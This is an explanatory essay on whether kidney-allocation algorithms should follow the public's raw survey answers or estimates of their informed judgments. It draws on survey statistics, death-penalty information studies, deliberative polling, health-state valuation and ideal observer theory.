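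Even when race is hidden from respondents, a postcode can reveal it. Researchers can check whether race still affects the result by comparing how often black and white patients who are otherwise alike get a kidney. Somebody running the system has to know the patients' race to do this, even though the respondents don't. Hiding a patient's background can also make another feature misleading. Sinnott-Armstrong and Skorburg describe a patient who joined the waiting list late because others had better doctors and were diagnosed earlier. A respondent who sees only the dates will treat his short wait as a reason to put him last.

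### Why more respondents do not help

An invented example shows how much ignorance it takes to change a result. As before, Patient A used to have three drinks a day and Patient B has no history of drinking. Suppose that doctors have established, as they have not in reality, that A's past drinking makes no difference to the transplant. Among respondents who know this, 70% choose A. Among those who think that the drinking will ruin the kidney, only 40% do. If *u* is the misinformed share of respondents, the total share choosing A is

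0.7 × (1 − *u*) + 0.4 × *u* = 0.7 − 0.3*u*

When half of respondents are misinformed, patient A still wins with 55%. The two patients tie when two thirds are misinformed, and B wins above that share. If 80% are misinformed, A loses with 46%, although 70% of all respondents would choose A if the misinformed learned the facts and then answered like the rest.

A larger sample makes this worse in one respect. When 80% of respondents are misinformed, a small survey may still favour A by luck, but a large one almost never will.

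| Respondents | Margin of random error | Chance that most of them choose A |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | ±10 points | 18% |
| 1,000 | ±3 points | 0.5% |
| 10,000 | ±1 point | Practically zero |

Random error shrinks with the square root of the sample size, but a larger sample does not reduce the 24-point gap between the raw 46% and the informed 70%, because the added respondents are as likely to be misinformed as the earlier ones. As the sample grows, a designer who looks only at the margin of error will become more confident in choosing the wrong patient.

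Close choices are much more easily reversed. If informed respondents favoured A by only 55% to 45%, and the false belief still lowered support for A by 30 points, the result would reverse once more than a sixth of respondents held it. But a false belief that left more than half of its holders choosing A could not reverse this result, however common it was. In a kidney exchange, an error that does not change the order of the scores may also do little harm.

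In the American survey, the young patient with skin cancer in remission beat the young heavy drinker by 201 votes to 88. For the drinker to win, at least 57 of the 201, more than a quarter, would have had to change their minds. Better information could have changed that many votes if many of these respondents had overestimated the harm of past drinking or been too optimistic about the cancer, but the survey didn't record what they believed about either.

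### Condorcet's jury theorem

Freedman and colleagues say that their method fits with research that treats voting as a way of estimating an underlying truth. The classic result of this kind is Condorcet's jury theorem, which gives a mathematical reason for trusting large groups. Suppose that one of two answers is correct, each voter has the same probability *p* of choosing it, with *p* above one half, and the voters' errors are independent. Then a majority of a group is more likely to be right than one person, and its probability of being right approaches 1 as the group grows.

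With three voters who are each right 60% of the time, the majority is right if all three are or if exactly two are:

0.6³ + 3 × 0.6² × 0.4 = 0.216 + 0.432 = 0.648

With 101 such voters, the majority is right about 98% of the time. By the same theorem, if each voter is right only 40% of the time, the majority of 101 is right about 2% of the time, so adding voters makes the majority less likely to be right.

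Independence is the condition that surveys are most likely to break. Respondents read the same newspapers and react to the same alarming words, so when one of them misjudges a disease, many others probably misjudge it in the same direction. Suppose that for 70% of medical questions common sense is a good guide and each person has a 75% chance of being right, while for the other 30% a popular misconception lowers that chance to 25%. Each person is then right 60% of the time on average, since 0.7 × 0.75 + 0.3 × 0.25 = 0.6. But the majority answer in a large survey will be right on nearly all of the first group of questions and wrong on nearly all of the second, so its accuracy approaches 70%. Recruiting more people from the same population won't raise that limit, but recruiting people who don't share the misconception might, which is one reason to include nurses or patients.

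The theorem also applies only to questions that have a correct answer. The question of whether a cancer will return has one, even if nobody knows it yet. It is much less clear that there is a correct weight to give dependent children, and if there isn't, the theorem gives no reason to trust the majority there. Even if there is, we would have to know that most people are better than chance at finding it.

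### Do people repeat their own choices?

Boerstler, Keswani and colleagues (2024), in *On The Stability of Moral Preferences*, tested a different weakness in surveys by repeating questions about which of two patients should get a kidney, on up to ten days over two weeks. Each session had 60 choices. Six pairs of patients appeared in every session, once per session in a smaller study and twice per session in a larger one. The researchers shuffled the patients' positions and the order of their features so that people were less likely to notice the repeats. They analysed only people who answered at least half of the questions, which left 19 of the 30 recruited for the smaller study and 52 of the 82 recruited for the larger.

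Boerstler and colleagues designed three of the six pairs to be easy and three to be controversial. In the larger study, respondents stuck to their usual choice at least 99% of the time on each easy pair, but departed from it between 12% and 14% of the time on the controversial ones. Of the 52 respondents, 47 changed an answer at least once. Judging by the averages and spread they report, two answers from the same person to the same controversial question would differ about a fifth of the time.

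Haste doesn't seem to explain the inconsistent answers, because people took longer when they went against their usual choice. For one pair, they averaged 13.7 seconds instead of 9.1. The number of facts to compare doesn't explain the inconsistency alone either, since one easy pair differed in all five features, as the controversial pairs did, and still got consistent answers. These findings count against confusion as the main explanation, but six pairs are too few to rule it out.

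How close the two patients were in score explains more of the changed answers. The researchers estimated how much weight each respondent gave each feature and used those weights to score both patients. Respondents changed their answers more often when the scores were close. Part of this link is built in, because the changed answers helped determine the weights. Someone who keeps switching between two patients will end up with weights that give them nearly equal scores. But the finding is plausible, and it fits the longer response times.

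Boerstler and colleagues also fitted a separate model to each session and compared the models' predictions for every possible pair of patients. Predictions from two models of the same person matched about 80% of the time, while predictions from models of different people matched about 74% of the time. This gap understates how much more people agree with themselves than with others, because the models of different people used all of each person's sessions, while the models of the same person used one session each. With far less data, the single-session models' predictions would differ more even if the person never wavered. For an imaginary respondent who followed fixed rules perfectly, predictions from different sessions matched only 88% to 89% of the time. Real respondents fell roughly eight points short of that benchmark, and this shortfall is a better measure of how much they changed.

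Asking a question again identifies the choices that a respondent finds close, but not the ones that rest on ignorance or a false belief. Someone who wrongly believes that a cancer will return can give the same mistaken answer ten times. Answers can also remain unstable after respondents are given a major fact. The researchers stated how many years each patient would gain, and people still wavered.

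False beliefs and unstable answers also affect totals differently. A false belief can reverse the result if enough people share it, but instability can do so only if one side switches more often than the other. If both sides switch equally often, the result moves towards an even split but not past it, and a large enough survey will still find the right winner. For example, suppose 70% of people usually favour Patient A, and everyone gives the opposite of their usual answer 14% of the time. A then gets 0.7 × 0.86 + 0.3 × 0.14, or about 64%. But if A has 55% support, and A's supporters switch 20% of the time while B's switch only 5% of the time, A ends up with 46%.

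Sheraz and colleagues, who appear to have used the same data, tested whether information about how stable respondents were would help a group model predict their choices. Accuracy rose by up to 0.2 percentage points or fell by up to 0.7, depending on the dataset and the type of model. Such small changes are unsurprising if most pairs were not close, but a kidney exchange needs a tie-breaker for the close pairs too.

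### How people reach their choices

Keswani and colleagues conducted their interviews partly to see what lies behind such answers. Between January and July 2024, they asked their 20 participants, recruited online, to imagine joining a hospital committee that was writing new rules for allocating kidneys. Each participant first named features that should and shouldn't count, then thought aloud about three pairs of patients. The researchers built the first pair from two features the participant had called important, and took the other two from the controversial pairs in the stability study. Those two pairs again divided people, with 14 choosing Patient A in one and 12 in the other.

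Four participants changed their minds about whether a feature was relevant. Two changed their minds about dependents when the interviewer asked for their reasons. Another had said that working hours after a transplant shouldn't matter, then realised while comparing two patients that they might indicate quality of life. The interviewer hadn't given these participants any new medical facts. They had noticed a consideration they already cared about, so their first answers came more from haste than from ignorance. A survey that took only first answers would have recorded views they gave up minutes later.

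Six participants expressed uncertainty about their judgments, and some said they needed more information about the patients and might choose differently if they had it. These statements are better evidence of ignorance than a changed answer, because these people could say that something was missing. They are still incomplete evidence, since someone with a confident false belief wouldn't ask for more information.

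Other participants filled the gaps without being asked. In one pair, Patient A had a dependent and would gain 10 years, while Patient B had no dependents and would gain 20. One participant chose A because they imagined a child who would be a young adult by the time the parent died. The description didn't say that the dependent was a child. Someone who pictured an elderly parent would have had a different reason to choose A, or perhaps none. Keswani and colleagues suggest that people may also fill the same gap differently on different occasions, in which case missing information would make their answers unstable. This is plausible, but they interviewed each person only once, so they couldn't test it.

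Interviews with twenty people can show that such assumptions occur, but not how common they are. The oldest participant who gave an age was 53, so nobody near 70 explained how age should count. People's explanations may also leave out some influences on their choices. Still, the interviews suggest a simple addition to a larger survey. After a respondent chooses between two patients, researchers could ask how many years she thought each would gain and whether she expected the cancer to return, then compare her estimates with a doctor's.

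## What changes when respondents are given the facts

Comparing respondents' guesses with a doctor's estimates can identify who is wrong about a patient's prognosis, but it can't show whom they would have chosen if they had been right. Someone who expects Patient C's skin cancer to return might switch to C once she learns that it probably won't, or she might still choose Patient B because he has a dependent. Researchers who want her informed judgment have to estimate it. They can give the facts to randomly chosen respondents and compare their answers with everyone else's. They can also test what respondents know and predict how they would answer if they had scored perfectly, or let people learn about the subject and discuss it before they answer.

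Much of the evidence on how well this works comes from studies of the death penalty, elections and the value of health, where researchers have examined uninformed opinion for decades.

### Giving the facts to half of the respondents

Suppose researchers tell a random half of their respondents the outlook for Patient C and tell the other half nothing. In this invented example, 40% of the uninformed half choose C over B, compared with 52% of the informed half. Because the halves were chosen at random, they should be alike in age, education and values. If the survey is large enough to rule out luck, the information caused the 12-point difference.

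Those 12 points measure the effect of receiving a fact, which is usually smaller than the effect of knowing it, because some people skim the paragraph and others knew the fact already. Suppose a short quiz finds that 60% of the informed half know the prognosis, against 20% of the other half. The paragraph then taught the prognosis to 40% of its readers. If it affected answers only by teaching people the prognosis, it raised support for C in that group by 12 / 0.40 = 30 points. And if everyone who didn't know would have reacted in the same way, full knowledge would raise support for C to

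0.40 + 0.80 × 0.30 = 0.64

That is well above the 52% in the informed half. But the last step is unreliable, because people who read a paragraph without taking it in may be less interested in the subject or more set in their views.

Respondents may also guess what the researchers want. Someone who reads a reassuring paragraph about skin cancer, and then has to choose between a patient with skin cancer and one without, could easily infer that the cancer isn't supposed to count against the patient. The choice of facts matters too, because a designer could help Patient C while telling respondents only true things, by correcting only the mistakes that count against him.

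### Justice Marshall's prediction

In *Furman v. Georgia* (1972), US Supreme Court Justice Thurgood Marshall wrote that Americans knew almost nothing about the death penalty and that, if they were fully informed, they would find it "shocking, unjust, and unacceptable". But he expected information to have little effect on people who support it as retribution, believing that murderers deserve to die. Researchers have been testing his prediction ever since.

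The first test of this hypothesis was Vidmar and Sarat's *Public Opinion, the Death Penalty, and the Eighth Amendment* (1976). According to Clarke, Lambert and Whitt's *Executing the Innocent* (2001), 181 randomly chosen residents of Amherst, Massachusetts, each read one of four essays. One covered the weaknesses of the argument that executions deter murder, another covered problems such as racial discrimination and botched executions, a third covered both, and the fourth, a control, was about something else. Support fell substantially among people who read about the death penalty, but a majority still did not oppose it, so Sinnott-Armstrong and Skorburg are too generous when they write that the study confirmed the hypothesis.

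An hour spent reading an essay is hardly enough to make anyone fully informed, so later researchers gave people more material and more time. These researchers include Vidmar and Dittenhoffer in Canada; Bohm, Clark and Aveni (1991), in *Knowledge and death penalty opinion*; and Wright, Bohm and Jamieson.

| Study | Participants | Information | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vidmar and Sarat, 1976 | 181 residents of Amherst | One essay, in a session of an hour | Substantial fall in support, but no majority against |
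| Vidmar and Dittenhoffer, 1981 | 39 Canadian students | A 3,500-word essay, library readings and group discussion | About half in favour before; 24% in favour and 71% opposed after |
| Bohm, Clark and Aveni, 1991 | 272 students in Alabama, 190 of them in the class | A 40-hour class over four weeks | Modest fall; most of the class still in favour |
| Wright, Bohm and Jamieson, 1995 | 106 students, 38 of them in the class | A course on the death penalty | Slight fall |

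Only the Canadian students reacted as Marshall predicted, and their study was the smallest. It had 39 people, some of them in a control group, so a few changes of mind could move the percentages a lot. The Alabama result is much stronger evidence against Marshall's prediction than the Amherst one, because the Alabama students spent 40 hours on the subject and most of them still supported the death penalty. But they had chosen the class, so they may have reacted differently from a random sample.

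A defender of Marshall could reply that even 40 hours isn't enough. Clarke and colleagues ask how much information would be enough, and if nobody can say, no result could count against the hypothesis. Still, the reply has some force. Around the fiftieth anniversary of *Furman*, 122 students at a Catholic university in the northeastern United States took semester-long courses on the death penalty from one instructor. Their average score on a knowledge test rose from 49% to only 64%, and their average opposition to the death penalty rose by about two points on a scale from 11 to 55.

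The material in the early studies was also one-sided. Vidmar and Sarat's essays criticized the death penalty, and Clarke and colleagues note that none of the earlier studies gave people all the reasons on both sides. The falls in support may therefore partly reflect persuasion. The instructor of the 122 students taught both sides and tried to hide her own view, and opinions changed little. This would make sense if slanted material had caused part of the earlier changes, but also if the students hadn't learned very much. Kennedy-Kollar and Mandery (2010), in *Testing the Marshall Hypothesis and its Antithesis*, studied how biased information affected both supporters and opponents, rather than assuming that there was one objective set of facts to teach.

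Balanced information can push people further apart. In 1979 Lord and colleagues gave evidence about the death penalty to 24 students who supported it and 24 who opposed it, and both groups became more convinced of what they already thought. If this happened in a kidney survey, the average answer could stay the same while respondents' views diverged, and a designer who looked only at the average would conclude that the facts had made no difference.

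### Facts that are beside the point

The evidence supports Marshall's exception better than his main prediction. Vidmar and Sarat found that participants who strongly endorsed retribution barely changed their views, while the others changed theirs more. Bohm, Clark and Aveni found the same pattern among some of their students. In a 1983 survey of 500 northern Californians by Ellsworth and Ross, most people said they would not change their minds if they turned out to be wrong about deterrence. This result is weaker evidence, because people may not be good at predicting how they would react.

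These unchanged answers are not irrational. Whether executions deter anyone doesn't matter to someone who thinks murderers deserve to die. Similarly, figures on how long drinkers' transplants last don't matter to respondents who blame a heavy drinker for his illness. Their raw and informed judgments are the same, at least with respect to these facts.

But other facts can still matter, as Clarke and colleagues argue against Marshall. Someone who supports executions because the guilty deserve them should care how often courts convict the innocent. Clarke and colleagues tested this by giving a small convenience sample an essay about wrongful convictions, which included an estimate that one prisoner on death row had been exonerated for every five to seven executed. Support weakened among people at every point on the scale, though few changed their views dramatically. The result fits the argument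 but doesn't establish it, because they assumed that many participants were retributivists.

Other evidence about innocence is mixed. Lambert and Clarke found in 2001 that an essay on innocence significantly reduced support for the death penalty, while an essay on deterrence did not. Among the 122 students, those who knew the facts about deterrence or cost were more opposed to the death penalty, but knowing about innocence made no significant difference.

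It is hard to predict which facts will change a given group's answers. For a kidney survey, it would help to ask respondents the reasons for their choices and then give them facts relevant to those reasons. For instance, an estimate of how long each patient would live is useful only to respondents who care about the years gained.

People's answers also depend on the options they are given. Wright, Bohm and Jamieson found that fewer people would support the death penalty if the alternative was a guaranteed life sentence without parole. Similarly, respondents deciding which patient should get a kidney face a very different choice if they are told the other patient will die within a year than if they are told he will probably get another kidney next year.

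### How long the change lasts

Bohm and Vogel (2004), in *More than ten years after*, followed 120 students who had taken the Alabama class in 1988 or 1989. Support for the death penalty in the abstract fell significantly after the class, but it was back at its starting level two to three years later and slightly above it after more than ten years. Answers to questions about personal involvement changed little throughout. They conclude that their results give little support to the idea that an informed public would generally oppose the death penalty. The later figures are less certain because only 69 students gave usable replies at the second follow-up, compared with 106 at the first.

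The students may have gone back to their old views because they forgot the facts, in which case their answers at the end of the class could still have been real informed judgments. Or they may have been trying to please the instructor, who was also the researcher, and those answers never reflected what they thought. They may also have remembered the facts but changed their minds after hearing other arguments. To tell these explanations apart, researchers would need to repeat the knowledge test at each follow-up. If students who still knew the facts had also gone back to their old views, forgetting couldn't be their reason.

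A smaller study, Sandys (1995), surveyed 23 students about a year after a course on the death penalty and found instead that their views had not reverted to what they were before the course. These students had led many of the class discussions, which may have made the change last, but a year may also have been too short for them to revert.

A kidney exchange algorithm uses the answers respondents gave on the day of the survey, so they don't need to remember a prognosis for ten years. The rebound matters more if the hospital expects the public to accept the result, because a survey that informs its respondents could produce weights they would reject two years later, after forgetting why they chose them.

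### Predicting informed answers from a knowledge test

Researchers can also estimate informed judgments without teaching anyone anything. Suppose a survey asks whether a kidney exchange should ignore past drinking and tests what each respondent knows about it. The test gives a knowledge score *K* from 0 to 1. With invented numbers, the line that best fits the answers is

support = 0.30 + 0.25*K*

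If the average score is 0.4, average support for ignoring past drinking is 0.30 + 0.25 × 0.4, or 40%. If everyone scored 1, predicted support would be 55%, so the majority view would change from counting past drinking to ignoring it.

People with perfect scores may differ from the rest of the population in ways other than knowledge, so their answers may not match what the whole population would say with full knowledge. Suppose half of the population is under 50, and support for ignoring past drinking is 0.30 + 0.40*K* in that half and 0.30 + 0.10*K* in the older half. With full knowledge, 70% of younger people and 40% of older people would support it, which again averages 55%. But if four fifths of the people with perfect scores are under 50, 64% of them will support it. Regression avoids this problem by keeping each person's age, income and other measured traits the same and changing only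 the knowledge score.

The prediction of 55% is not yet evidence that knowledge changes anyone's mind, because the line compares people who know more with people who know less. The designer wants to know what would happen if the same people learned more. Suppose a third of respondents have a relative with kidney disease. They have an average knowledge score of 0.8, and 50% of them support ignoring past drinking. Everyone else has an average score of 0.2, and 35% of them support it. Average knowledge is then 0.4, average support is 40%, and the line 0.30 + 0.25*K* passes through both groups. But if the first group's higher support comes entirely from having a relative with the disease, teaching everyone the facts would leave support at 40%.

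Researchers can add family experience to the regression if they asked about it and enough people without sick relatives know a lot. They can't adjust for a trait that nobody measured. Sympathy could also lead to knowledge, since people who already sympathise with drinkers may read more about them. And if nobody in the survey scores above 0.7, the prediction for a score of 1 assumes that the line continues straight.

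Political scientists have used this method to study elections. In *How smart is the American voter?*, Bartels describes his 1996 study of presidential elections from 1972 to 1992, in which he compared people's votes with the votes they would have cast if "fully informed". He estimated the informed votes from how knowledge was related to voting among people with similar social and demographic traits. He wanted to test two reasons for thinking that ignorance does little harm.

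One reason uninformed people might choose as they would if informed is that they use shortcuts. The political scientist Samuel Popkin gives the example of Gerald Ford, who tried to eat a tamale without removing the husk and so revealed that he knew little about Mexican American culture. Bartels replies that nobody has shown that Ford was less sensitive to Mexican American voters' concerns than his rival, Ronald Reagan. The word "cancer" may be a similar shortcut for respondents who don't know what remission means. The other reason is that individual mistakes might cancel out in a large electorate. Bartels's estimates contradicted both explanations.

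Researchers who applied the method to policy questions from the 1988 and 1992 American election surveys also found that ignorance could distort the public's overall view. On some issues the public looked more progressive than it would have if informed, and on others more conservative. A designer therefore can't correct for ignorance by moving every answer a few points in one direction. A later analysis of elections, which also estimated who would vote, is more reassuring. In its simulations, greater knowledge mostly raised turnout and strengthened existing leanings, and the few changed votes largely cancelled out. The disagreement suggests that estimates of what an informed public would choose depend a good deal on the statistical model.

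Researchers measured what the 122 students knew before and after the course, which allows a rough check on the method. At the end of the course, students who knew more were more opposed to the death penalty, even after the researchers allowed for traits such as gender and race. Based on the strength of that relationship, the average student's gain in knowledge should have raised opposition by about three points, but opposition rose by about two. The prediction was fairly close, but the sample was small and there was no control group, so the result is weak evidence that such predictions can be trusted elsewhere.

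The same idea would work with the Bradley-Terry model. Researchers would let the patients' scores depend on what respondents know. For Patients C and B, an invented version might be

log(*p_C* / *p_B*) = −0.8 + 1.2*K*

At the average knowledge score of 0.4, *p_C* is 0.73 times *p_B*, so the model predicts that 42% of respondents will choose C. At a score of 1, *p_C* is 1.49 times *p_B*, and the prediction rises to 60%. The algorithm would use the scores for *K* = 1, so it would rank C above B even though most respondents chose B. This result doesn't establish whether a system should follow a choice that most respondents didn't make.

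### Learning and discussing before answering

The best-known way of letting people deliberate is the deliberative poll, which the political scientist James Fishkin developed. Organisers survey a random sample of the population and send its members balanced briefing material. The participants then meet, often for a weekend, to discuss the subject in small moderated groups and question experts who disagree with one another. Afterwards they answer the survey again, and the organisers treat the second answers as an estimate of what the whole population would think if it had the same opportunity.

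Unlike respondents to an online survey, who are given a paragraph to read, participants in such a meeting can ask for the facts they need. They can ask a surgeon about skin cancer and a patient about dialysis. They may also hear a consideration they had missed, such as what a parent's death would mean for a small child.

The estimate depends on who turns up. Someone who spends many hours a week on dialysis may not be able to give up a weekend, and people who enjoy arguing about ethics are probably more likely to accept the invitation. Organisers can compare those who attend with those who decline, but only on traits they have measured. They also have to choose the briefing material and the experts, so they can steer the result, just as researchers can when they write a paragraph of facts.

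Discussion can improve people's judgment or simply make them agree. If one confident person in a group of ten insists that past drinking ruins a new kidney, and the other nine believe him, the survey will count the same mistake ten times. If the ten had answered separately, they might have made different mistakes, some of which would have cancelled out. A moderator and an expert reduce this risk but can't remove it.

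Even if views change, a deliberative poll alone can't show whether the facts or the discussion changed them. The Canadian death penalty study, which produced by far the largest change of the early tests, has the same problem because it was the one that combined long readings with group discussion. To separate the two effects, organisers could randomly assign some people to read the material at home and others to read it and then meet. A third group that only answered the survey twice would show how much opinion changed for unrelated reasons, such as a news story about a transplant.

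### Telling the public how patients adapt

Health economists have tried to convey to respondents what it is like to live with an illness, which is harder to convey than a survival rate. They often ask the public to value states of health, so that a health service can compare treatments with different kinds of benefit. One standard questionnaire, the EQ-5D, describes a patient's mobility, self-care, usual activities, pain or discomfort, and anxiety or depression. *Experience-based utility and own health state valuation* points out that healthy people learn little from such a description about how these problems would affect their lives.

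People who have had a chronic illness for years usually rate their lives higher than healthy people expect. One explanation is that healthy people imagine the terrible first weeks and forget that patients adapt. If so, researchers can give them the missing fact.

*Sick but satisfied* describes experiments in which respondents chose between a shorter life in full health and a longer life in poor health. Some descriptions of poor health included how satisfied the person was with their health or life. This information made respondents more likely to choose the longer life in poor health when satisfaction was high, and the shorter, healthy life when satisfaction with health was low.

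The exception was extreme pain, where saying that the person was dissatisfied with their health made no significant difference, perhaps because respondents had already assumed it. A fact can only change a judgment if it differs from what the respondent had imagined. Respondents' satisfaction with their own lives generally didn't affect their choices, so the effect in the other cases probably came from the description rather than from the kind of person who read it.

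A satisfaction rating is an unusual sort of fact, though, because it is the patient's own verdict on his life. A respondent who reads it doesn't learn how he manages the stairs or what he has given up, and she may just adopt his verdict as her own. She would then be deferring to him rather than judging for herself, as she would if she understood his daily life.

Another approach is to ask people to think through how they would adapt. In *Considering adaptation in preference elicitations* (2008), Damschroder, Zikmund-Fisher and Ubel designed a randomised experiment in which some people thought about their own ability to adapt before valuing chronic conditions. Their earlier online survey of 359 people, *The impact of considering adaptation in health state valuation* (2005), used person trade-offs, which ask how many people one treatment programme would have to help to be as good as another.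 Thinking about adaptation gives respondents reasons as well as a conclusion. But the exercise is also a strong hint, because someone who has just spent several minutes thinking about how well she would cope may feel she ought to give a higher rating. Asking other respondents to think about how they might fail to adapt would show how much of any change came from the hint.

*Experience-based utility and own health state valuation* cites a review that found 14 studies, all published by 2009, in which researchers tried to inform the public before asking people to value health. Some of the same researchers were also developing a broader questionnaire, covering well-being as well as symptoms, which they expected to narrow the gap between the public's values and patients' own. If it does, improving the descriptions in the survey may matter more than teaching respondents about health beforehand.

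In a kidney exchange, information about how patients adapt to dialysis matters most when the patients have been on it for different lengths of time. If one patient has been on dialysis for six years and another started last month, a respondent who imagines six years of misery may put the first patient ahead, while a respondent who knows that the first months are hardest may put the second ahead.

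### Fitting an allocation algorithm to informed answers

In an experiment on liver allocation, Drezga-Kleiminger and colleagues gave respondents different explanations for a patient's risk and got very different answers. But each respondent chose between only two patients, which isn't enough to set the weights of an allocation algorithm. Freedman and colleagues collected enough choices to set the weights but gave everyone the same information.

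Combining the two designs would be fairly simple. Researchers would give a randomly chosen half of their respondents a doctor's account of each patient, including the likely years of life with and without a transplant, the outlook for the skin cancer, and how uncertain the evidence on past drinking is. Both halves would then judge the same 28 pairs and take a short knowledge test. The researchers would fit a separate set of scores to each half's judgments and run the simulated kidney exchange once with each set. Since the simulations barely changed when the scores kept the same order, the main result would be whether any of the eight profiles changed rank.

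The original survey would be too small to detect a reversal in the closest choices. With 289 respondents split into two halves, the difference between the halves on a single pair has a margin of error of about 12 points. Tom, the young heavy drinker with cancer in remission, beat Ruth, the older light drinker, by 52% to 48%, so a change of three points would reverse that result. The researchers would need more than 4,000 respondents to reduce the margin of error to three points. They would need far fewer to test whether a doctor's account could overturn the preference for a young patient with cancer over a young heavy drinker, because that would take a change of about 20 points.

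## Whether a system should follow the judgments people would make if informed

Suppose a hospital runs this larger experiment and finds that reading a doctor's account changes which patient most people choose. Most people who read nothing choose Patient B over Patient C, whose skin cancer is in remission, while most who read the account choose C. The hospital can give its algorithm only one of these answers. If it uses the informed answer, C gets a kidney that most of the public, who have never read the account, would give to B.

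Sinnott-Armstrong and Skorburg would favour the judgments people would make if informed. Their proposal, Artificial Improved Democracy, starts with the hybrid method, which produces a model of each person's choices or of a whole group's. Researchers then correct the models for ignorance, confusion and bias, so that they predict what people would choose without those faults. The proposal is called democratic because it starts from the public's opinions and artificial because a computer program makes the predictions. Sinnott-Armstrong and Skorburg compare it to satellite navigation, which drivers often trust over their own instincts because they know they don't know the route.

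Their case amounts to this argument:

- A system should follow the values people hold.
- A judgment that rests on ignorance of facts people themselves find relevant does not express those values.
- Researchers can predict the judgments people would make if they knew those facts.
- So the system should follow the prediction.

A respondent's raw judgment may fail to express her values, but this doesn't quite show that a system should follow her informed judgment instead. Her informed judgment may fail to express them too, for instance if the new facts frighten her. The argument also needs the claim that informed judgments express people's values better than raw ones do, and most of the objections are to that claim.

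The claim that a system should follow people's values also needs a limit. Savulescu, Gyngell and Kahane point out in *Collective Reflective Equilibrium in Practice (CREP) and controversial novel technologies* that policymakers should ignore a preference for saving one's own ethnic group, however many people share it. Artificial Improved Democracy would remove such a preference as a bias, because most respondents agree that race shouldn't count. But in a country where most people wanted a patient's religion to count, the same test wouldn't remove it. Designers could exclude such features on other grounds, as Sinnott-Armstrong and Skorburg say, but those grounds would have to come from somewhere other than the survey.

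### Evidence of what is right, or of what people value

The proposal draws on ideal observer theory, which Sinnott-Armstrong and Skorburg trace to Roderick Firth's 1951 article *Ethical Absolutism and the Ideal Observer*. Roughly, the theory holds that we are justified in believing an act wrong if and only if ideal observers would disapprove of it and of other acts of the same kind. Sinnott-Armstrong and Skorburg require these observers to be informed, rational and impartial, which rules out the three faults they want to correct. The theory also needs an account of which acts are of the same kind. It would be arbitrary to disapprove of killing a bald man but approve of killing a similar man with hair, but it makes sense to distinguish killing out of hatred from killing in self-defence. This is partly why the kidney surveys are designed to identify morally relevant features.

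Some philosophers think an ideal observer's disapproval is what makes an act wrong. Others think it is only evidence of wrongness, as a high thermometer reading is evidence of a fever but doesn't cause the fever. Sinnott-Armstrong and Skorburg claim only that it is evidence, and they accept that ideal observers may sometimes be mistaken.

This more modest claim makes it easier to explain why anyone should correct people's judgments. A reader's comment on *Against utilitarianism*, an essay on the reasoning and AI website LessWrong, quotes an example from the philosopher David Enoch. We keep a watch's battery charged because the time doesn't depend on what the watch shows. If it did, a flat battery wouldn't matter. Similarly, if people's reactions made an act right or wrong, it would be hard to say why informed reactions should count for more than ignorant ones.

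But if we treat informed judgments as evidence, we need to know how reliable they are. Sinnott-Armstrong and Skorburg can say that nearly everyone already distrusts judgments based on ignorance, confusion or bias. That is a good reason to think that correcting these faults improves people's judgments, but not that the corrected judgments are reliable, since they may still have other faults.

A more basic objection is that no survey, even of informed people, can show what is right. Even if 90% of perfectly informed people would put parents first, that would only be a fact about what they would choose. Savulescu, Gyngell and Kahane warn against the "naturalistic fallacy" of confusing facts with values. Sinnott-Armstrong and Skorburg themselves write that a survey alone cannot determine which features really should count.

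The objection rules out using a survey as proof of what is right, but surveys still have two uses. Informed judgments can be evidence about right and wrong if there is some independent reason to trust them. They can also be evidence about what people value, which surveys can measure. A hospital choosing between two patients with equally good medical claims needs some rule, and it can follow the public's values because the public ought to have a say, without claiming that those values are correct. This second use seems enough for a kidney exchange that uses survey weights only to break ties. But it depends on people having a say, so overruling their answers weakens this use more than the first.

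### Whether facts reveal values or change them

Sinnott-Armstrong and Skorburg compare correcting a moral judgment with correcting a slip of the tongue. A tired speaker makes grammatical mistakes even though she knows the grammar, and linguists describing her language look past those mistakes. They think we can similarly identify the values someone really holds by looking past their ignorance and inattention.

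The comparison works well when a respondent's only problem is a false belief. In the online discussion of *Ideal Advisor Theories and Personal CEV*, another LessWrong essay, a commenter imagines someone about to drink a glass of bleach that he thinks is water. An accurate model of him predicts that he will drink it, even though he wants water. The remedy is to separate his values from his beliefs, replace the false beliefs with true ones, and work out what he would then choose. A designer could do the same for a respondent to the kidney survey, replacing her guess about Patient C's life expectancy with a doctor's estimate and leaving her values unchanged.

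The same commenter concedes that an accurate model of how people decide would be messy and getting coherent advice out of it isn't trivial. A respondent who says "he's had cancer" may be estimating years of life, expressing sympathy, or both, and the designer can't tell from her choices alone which part to replace.

It is also less clear what counts as a correction when people learn from experience. Suppose a respondent spends a week on a dialysis ward and comes out caring more about ending patients' suffering than about prolonging their lives. She may have understood something she had always cared about, or she may have grown fond of the patients she met. An experience can produce a strong desire for something without showing that it is worth having. In the commenter's own example, he would think heroin was a great idea if he were addicted to it, but that is no reason to give him any now.

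Artificial Improved Democracy gives a partial answer by counting new information only if respondents see it as relevant. But the effect of this test depends on when they are asked. If a respondent has to agree beforehand that a consideration is relevant, the test excludes those that hadn't occurred to her, including the kind that changed some minds in Keswani and colleagues' interviews. If she can agree afterwards, almost any experience that changes her values will pass, because she will judge its relevance by her new values.

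A cautious designer could first ask people, in general terms, whether life expectancy should count, and then correct only their beliefs about it. This would work for Patient C's prognosis but not for the week on the ward. The argument for following informed judgments is therefore strong for ordinary medical facts but much weaker for knowledge of what an illness is like.

### How much information is enough

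Philosophers have debated full information mostly in theories of well-being, where one influential view is that something is good for a person if she would want it when fully informed. Sobel (1994), in *Full Information Accounts of Well-Being*, argues that this approach is unworkable because a fully informed person would need to know what each of her possible lives would be like, and it is hard to see how one person could know that.

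*Against utilitarianism* reconstructs Sobel's argument by considering two ways a person might learn what different lives would be like for her. She could live them one after another and remember them all. But someone who remembers 20 healthy years doesn't experience dialysis as a person who has never been healthy does, so the order of the lives would affect her view of each. Or she could forget each life before starting the next. She would then judge each life as someone who remembered no other, but her judgments might contradict one another, and it is unclear which she should trust. Sobel also worries that someone who had known a perfect life might think her ordinary self would be better off dead.

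The essay replies that Sobel asks for too much, because his argument needs a judge who never makes a mistake, and we don't expect that of any other method of making moral decisions. One reader comments that if Alice spends a day with a good book while angry baboons beat up Bob all day, anyone can tell whose day was better without having lived both. This seems right, and it largely protects Artificial Improved Democracy from Sobel's objection. The paper needs respondents to be better informed than they are now, but it concedes that no AI will have all the information and says that perfection is unattainable.

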